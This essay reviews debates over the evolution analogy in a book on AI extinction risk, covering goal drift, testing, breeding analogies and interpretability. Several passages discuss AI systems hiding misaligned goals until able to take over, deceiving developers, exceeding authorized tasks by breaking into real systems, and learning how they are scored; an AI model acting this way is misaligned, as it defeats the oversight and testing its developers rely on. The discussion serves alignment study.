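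One reviewer thought the ice cream example showed much less than the book needs, because eating ice cream is only a small departure from eating berries. Spending one's whole life eating as much sugar as the body can survive would be truly alien, and hardly anyone does that. A reader answered that ice cream seems normal to us only because we are the ones who like it. That is a fair warning about our judgement, but the reviewer's point still holds. The example shows that preferences can develop in unexpected ways, but it doesn't show that the results are usually terrible.

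Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on the analogy alone. They call surprising effects of training on a system's preferences "complications", and admit that the danger would be much smaller if all of these were visible early and easy to fix. But they expect some to appear only after a system has thought and learned for a long time, revised its own goals or built other AI systems.

### What developers can do

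The philosopher Will MacAskill, who reviewed the book on X, objected that evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce creatures that would maximize their fitness in unfamiliar environments. Developers are trying to do the equivalent. MacAskill added that they can do at least four things that evolution could not:

- watch a system in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to bring out its faults;
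- shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, instead of choosing among randomly varied genomes;
- look inside the system with interpretability tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing;
- train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that only a tiny fraction of possible goals would suit us. MacAskill replied that most directions one could fire a gun in miss the target, but that this is little evidence that someone who is aiming will miss.

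CoinRun suggests how much deliberate training can help. Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin after training, also tried placing it randomly in just a few per cent of the training levels. This made agents much less likely to ignore the coin later. But the researchers had to suspect beforehand that the coin's position mattered. Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not have prepared Stone Age humans for contraceptives by exposing some of them early.

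Testing works very well for faults that have some chance of showing up. Suppose a fault appears in one situation in 1,000. The chance that a system with this fault gets through 10,000 independent tests is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. But suppose the fault appears only when the system could seize control of a company without anyone stopping it. If no test convincingly offers that opportunity, ten million tests will miss the fault as surely as ten.

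Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger says the analogy illustrates one specific point, which is that by default the link between what training rewards and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting is complicated and depends on accidents. Bensinger also restates the argument without evolution, saying that training for success tends to produce minds with many separate drives that happen to balance out in training, and that current AI systems do seem to be a mess of such drives. Bensinger adds that companies' fixes tend to hide faults rather than remove their causes, so a safeguard that works in English may fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

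Some fixes do seem to change the cause of a behavior. A reader of Bensinger's reply pointed to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. As the reader understood it, Moonshot had dealt with this better than other companies by basing rewards less on human approval and more on answers that a computer could check. That would weaken a cause of sycophancy, since people often approve of flattery.

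Collier discusses another example in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became jealous and hostile towards a journalist in 2023, as evidence that training can produce strange behaviour. Collier answers that such behaviour had become extremely rare by 2025, even though ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users. She adds that jealousy is hardly alien, as one would expect from systems that learn from human writing. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods that worked on a 2023 model may not work on much more capable ones.

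### One training run or the whole process

One defender of the book replied that MacAskill had criticized an argument the book does not make. In the defender's view, the analogy covers only a single training run, in which gradient descent works through its data before anyone looks at the result and makes changes. The defender takes the analogy to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and that nobody understands it well, which by itself supports only the modest conclusion that fools should not attempt to align a powerful AI.

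The stronger conclusion also requires that some faults are hard to see, that some are hard to fix, and that the worst may appear only after a system has changed itself or its surroundings. MacAskill's list responds to these premises. Varied tests and interpretability tools can reveal faults, while detailed shaping and training against power-seeking can prevent or fix them. The defender thought the odd behaviour of existing language models showed that current methods do neither well enough.

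A critic answered that the book never clearly separates a single run from the whole process of development, and that very few readers would think the analogy covers only a single run. If it applies only to an unsupervised run, the critic argued, the authors should explain what happens when developers examine the results and adjust, since that is how companies work. The defender could not remember such an explanation either, but thought that readers who accepted the further premises could supply it themselves. Another participant defended MacAskill's summary differently, arguing that the book offers rough, persuasive arguments rather than proofs, so a reviewer who finds the supporting premises weak can fairly say that the case rests mostly on the analogy.

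In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with the book's authors and says they have already answered the objections about evolution, in the book and elsewhere. But he thinks the problem is probably somewhat easier than they think.

The defender's version is a better argument than the one MacAskill attacked, but it relies much less on the human case. Natural selection had no engineers looking for faults, so human evolution offers no examples of engineers missing a fault or repairing it badly. Evidence for the premises about engineers has to come from AI.

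What developers do with a system that fails also matters. Suppose that of 100 training runs, 50 produce the intended goals, 40 produce faults that the tests reveal, and 10 produce faults that the tests cannot reveal. Suppose also that half of all repairs remove the fault and half only teach the system not to show it.

| What developers do with the 40 that fail | Systems that pass in the end | With a hidden fault | Share with a hidden fault |
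|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| Repair them until they pass | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Either policy is better than releasing all 100 systems untested, since half would have faults. But repairing the failures instead of discarding them almost doubles the share of approved systems with a hidden fault. Discarding them, though, wastes 40 expensive training runs. One alignment researcher, who otherwise mostly sides with the book, would require developers to start from scratch whenever a system fails tests in situations unlike its training, but doubts that the first company to build a human-level AI will be so careful.

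### Foxes, tigers and pugs

If trainers are more like breeders than like nature, the right comparison may be with domestic animals, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022. Christiano thinks that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down, would quite likely stay that way across the range of things that humans now do. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar case against chapter 4, on the grounds that breeders and AI developers both choose the environments in which they do the shaping.

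Breeding for friendliness can work quickly. In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia purely for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment for decades, reported in 1999 that 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation were eager for human contact and licked the experimenters as dogs do. By the twentieth generation the figure was 35 per cent. Some foxes also had floppy ears or curly tails, which nobody had selected for. However, later researchers pointed out that some of the unusual traits already existed on the Canadian fur farms where the foxes' ancestors came from.

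A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, argued that side effects like these are the real problem. Selection for camouflage left tigers free to be bright orange, which is obvious to us, because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing. Dog breeders at least start with a dog, whereas a neural network that passes its tests could have almost any internal workings.

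One critic replied that training does not select at random from all the networks that would pass. Gradient descent seems to favour simple rules, so counting all the complicated ways a network could pass is misleading. Developers can also supply billions of examples of what they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. The critic still found the situation terrifying. The simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the one the developers meant, as CoinRun shows, and they may not know which examples would rule it out. This seems a better account of the difficulty than the tiger, because it gives developers something to look for.

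In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with domestic animals, but in response to a different argument. Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition between AI systems would be a form of natural selection and would therefore make them selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that this depends on who is selecting. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich consider animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and they say current AI systems qualify because companies decide which ones to copy, release or withdraw.

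They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop an AI to kill. Animals can also go feral. AI systems would do the same if they began to copy themselves without human supervision, and blind selection could then take over.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument is circular. This reply works against Hendrycks, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose assistant has a reason to hide its plans even if it cares nothing about itself. It would only need a desire that its developers would remove, such as a desire for crowds of simulated users. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside the argument that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself.

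### Options that nobody can test

Another defender of the book thinks the comparison with breeding fails because nobody has ever bred an animal for friendliness, as was done with foxes, and then given it the power to rule its breeders. Humans went from having few options and little ability to change their surroundings to having many options and being able to change almost everything. A capable AI would go through the same kind of shift, from answering questions to being able to take over and run its own technology.

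This defender argues that developers cannot test for that shift in advance. They could increase a system's power gradually, but a rebellious general given one battalion at a time would wait for the last one before rebelling. They could also try to fool the system into believing that it could take over. But if researchers told you that you were emperor of the galaxy, you would not believe them, so they would learn little about how you would rule.

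The general is an example of a planner who already has a disloyal goal and is patient enough to hide it. We would learn more from gradual tests of a system whose loyalty weakened as its power grew, or one that could not hide its goals as well. Collier thinks people will have more than one chance to get alignment right if AI improves continuously. MacAskill similarly expects humans to align a system somewhat below human level, then use its help to align a slightly better one, and so on. Mowshowitz replies that progress is so fast that we will in effect get one try, though after many warnings. Bensinger thinks going slowly would help about as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold.

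A system's goals might not have to survive such a shift perfectly. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that alien goals are a serious problem in systems that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but that developers do not have to build such systems. Even a roughly corrigible system might let people correct its remaining faults. The alignment researcher who wanted failed systems scrapped used to think that any powerful system with imperfect goals would be a catastrophe, but changed their mind after reading MacAskill.

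MacAskill also suggests that an AI with the wrong goals might prefer a deal to a rebellion. Suppose its satisfaction is the square root of its share of the world's resources. A guaranteed 1 per cent gives it √0.01 = 0.1, while a rebellion with probability *p* of winning everything, and otherwise nothing, gives it an average of *p* × √1 = *p*. It will take the deal unless its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that people will keep the deal, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Such a deal could deter a moderately powerful system from rebelling, but would do little to deter one that is nearly certain to win.

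### Repairs and hidden faults

AI systems could also help developers fix faults in their models. Suppose a company gives AI agents a small model with ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents find ways to reduce all ten. If their methods worked in larger models too, correction could keep up with capabilities better than critics of the labs expect, because more capable AI would be better at finding fixes.

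If this works in larger models, correction could keep up with capabilities better than critics of the labs expect, because more capable AI would also be better at finding repairs. But the agents had a measure of each fault, so they could check whether a change helped. Their task was like repairing the 40 failures in the invented example above, not the ten that passed. Either kind of repair could also lower a deception score, since the model might deceive people less or deceive them in ways the measure misses.

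OpenAI reportedly held back a model that failed its safety tests. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

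Both sides could cite such a case. The company would have tried to produce a well-behaved model and failed, as chapter 4 would predict. But it would also have discovered the problem before the release and acted on it, which natural selection cannot do. The deception could be evidence that the model's goals had drifted, since a system that wanted only what its developers wanted would seldom have a reason to mislead them. Straying beyond its tasks would be harder to interpret, because a model can also do that when it misjudges what people have allowed.

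Of the tools MacAskill lists, interpretability should help most with hidden faults, because it does not rely on the faults showing up in a system's behaviour. But researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model works, and MacAskill claims only that interpretability tools give a partial understanding. The MIRI staff member who wrote about tigers recalls interpretability researchers saying that they were hopelessly behind. Developers can see more inside their systems than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with growing a plant suggests, but not enough to confirm that a system has the goals they intended.

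### Drifted goals and mistaken beliefs

When a system does something its developers did not want, its behaviour alone may not show whether its goals have drifted. For example, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test could go beyond its limits and break into a real organization's systems for quite different reasons.

They might want to find out how their developers score the test.

That would look like a drifted goal, since the developers presumably wanted agents to do the task within its limits. In training, an agent that knows what earns a high score will tend to get one, so an interest in scoring could grow as a taste for sugar did. Drift would not be certain, however, because an agent might want to know the scoring in order to understand its task, just as a student who asks what the examiners are looking for may simply want to do well. Even then, the agent would be ranking that knowledge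 above staying within the task's limits.

Or the agents might think the organization is not real. Their developer may have told them they were in a simulation but connected them to the internet by mistake. They would then be pursuing exactly the task they had been given. If they also ignored clear signs that their surroundings were real, they would be reckless as well as mistaken.

A mistaken belief and a bad ranking of outcomes can lead to the same act. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to an agent, and it goes ahead if

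1 > (chance that the target is real) × (harm if it is)

| Agent | Chance it gives to the target being real | How bad it ranks the harm | Expected harm | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and well informed | 30% | 20 | 6 | No |
| Mistaken about the situation | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Indifferent to the harm | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |

We can tell the last two apart by convincing the agent that the target is real. The mistaken agent will stop, much as people in the devaluation experiments stopped working for a reward once they learned that it had become a loss, while the indifferent agent will continue. Agents that ignored the signs would fall between the two. Their developer would have given them the false belief, but they would also have been too willing to keep believing it. Like Franklin with his cod, they might have accepted a convenient reason to do what they were already doing.

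A break-in like this would not show that the agents had acquired a goal of their own, as people came to want sweetness. The company could fix the false belief by setting up its tests properly. The recklessness would be a fault in how the agents weigh risks, and it could do harm in any task where they might be wrong about what is real.

Mistakes like this also complicate the argument about the emperor of the galaxy, which assumes that a system will suspect a test and behave too well. A system that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation may instead do things it would never do if it knew they were real. A developer who uses many simulated dangers to find faults may also teach a system that dangers are usually simulated.

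If an AI system cares about how its developers score it, it may score well only because it has worked out what they measure. The fox breeders could trust their tests partly because no fox was trying to learn how it was being scored.
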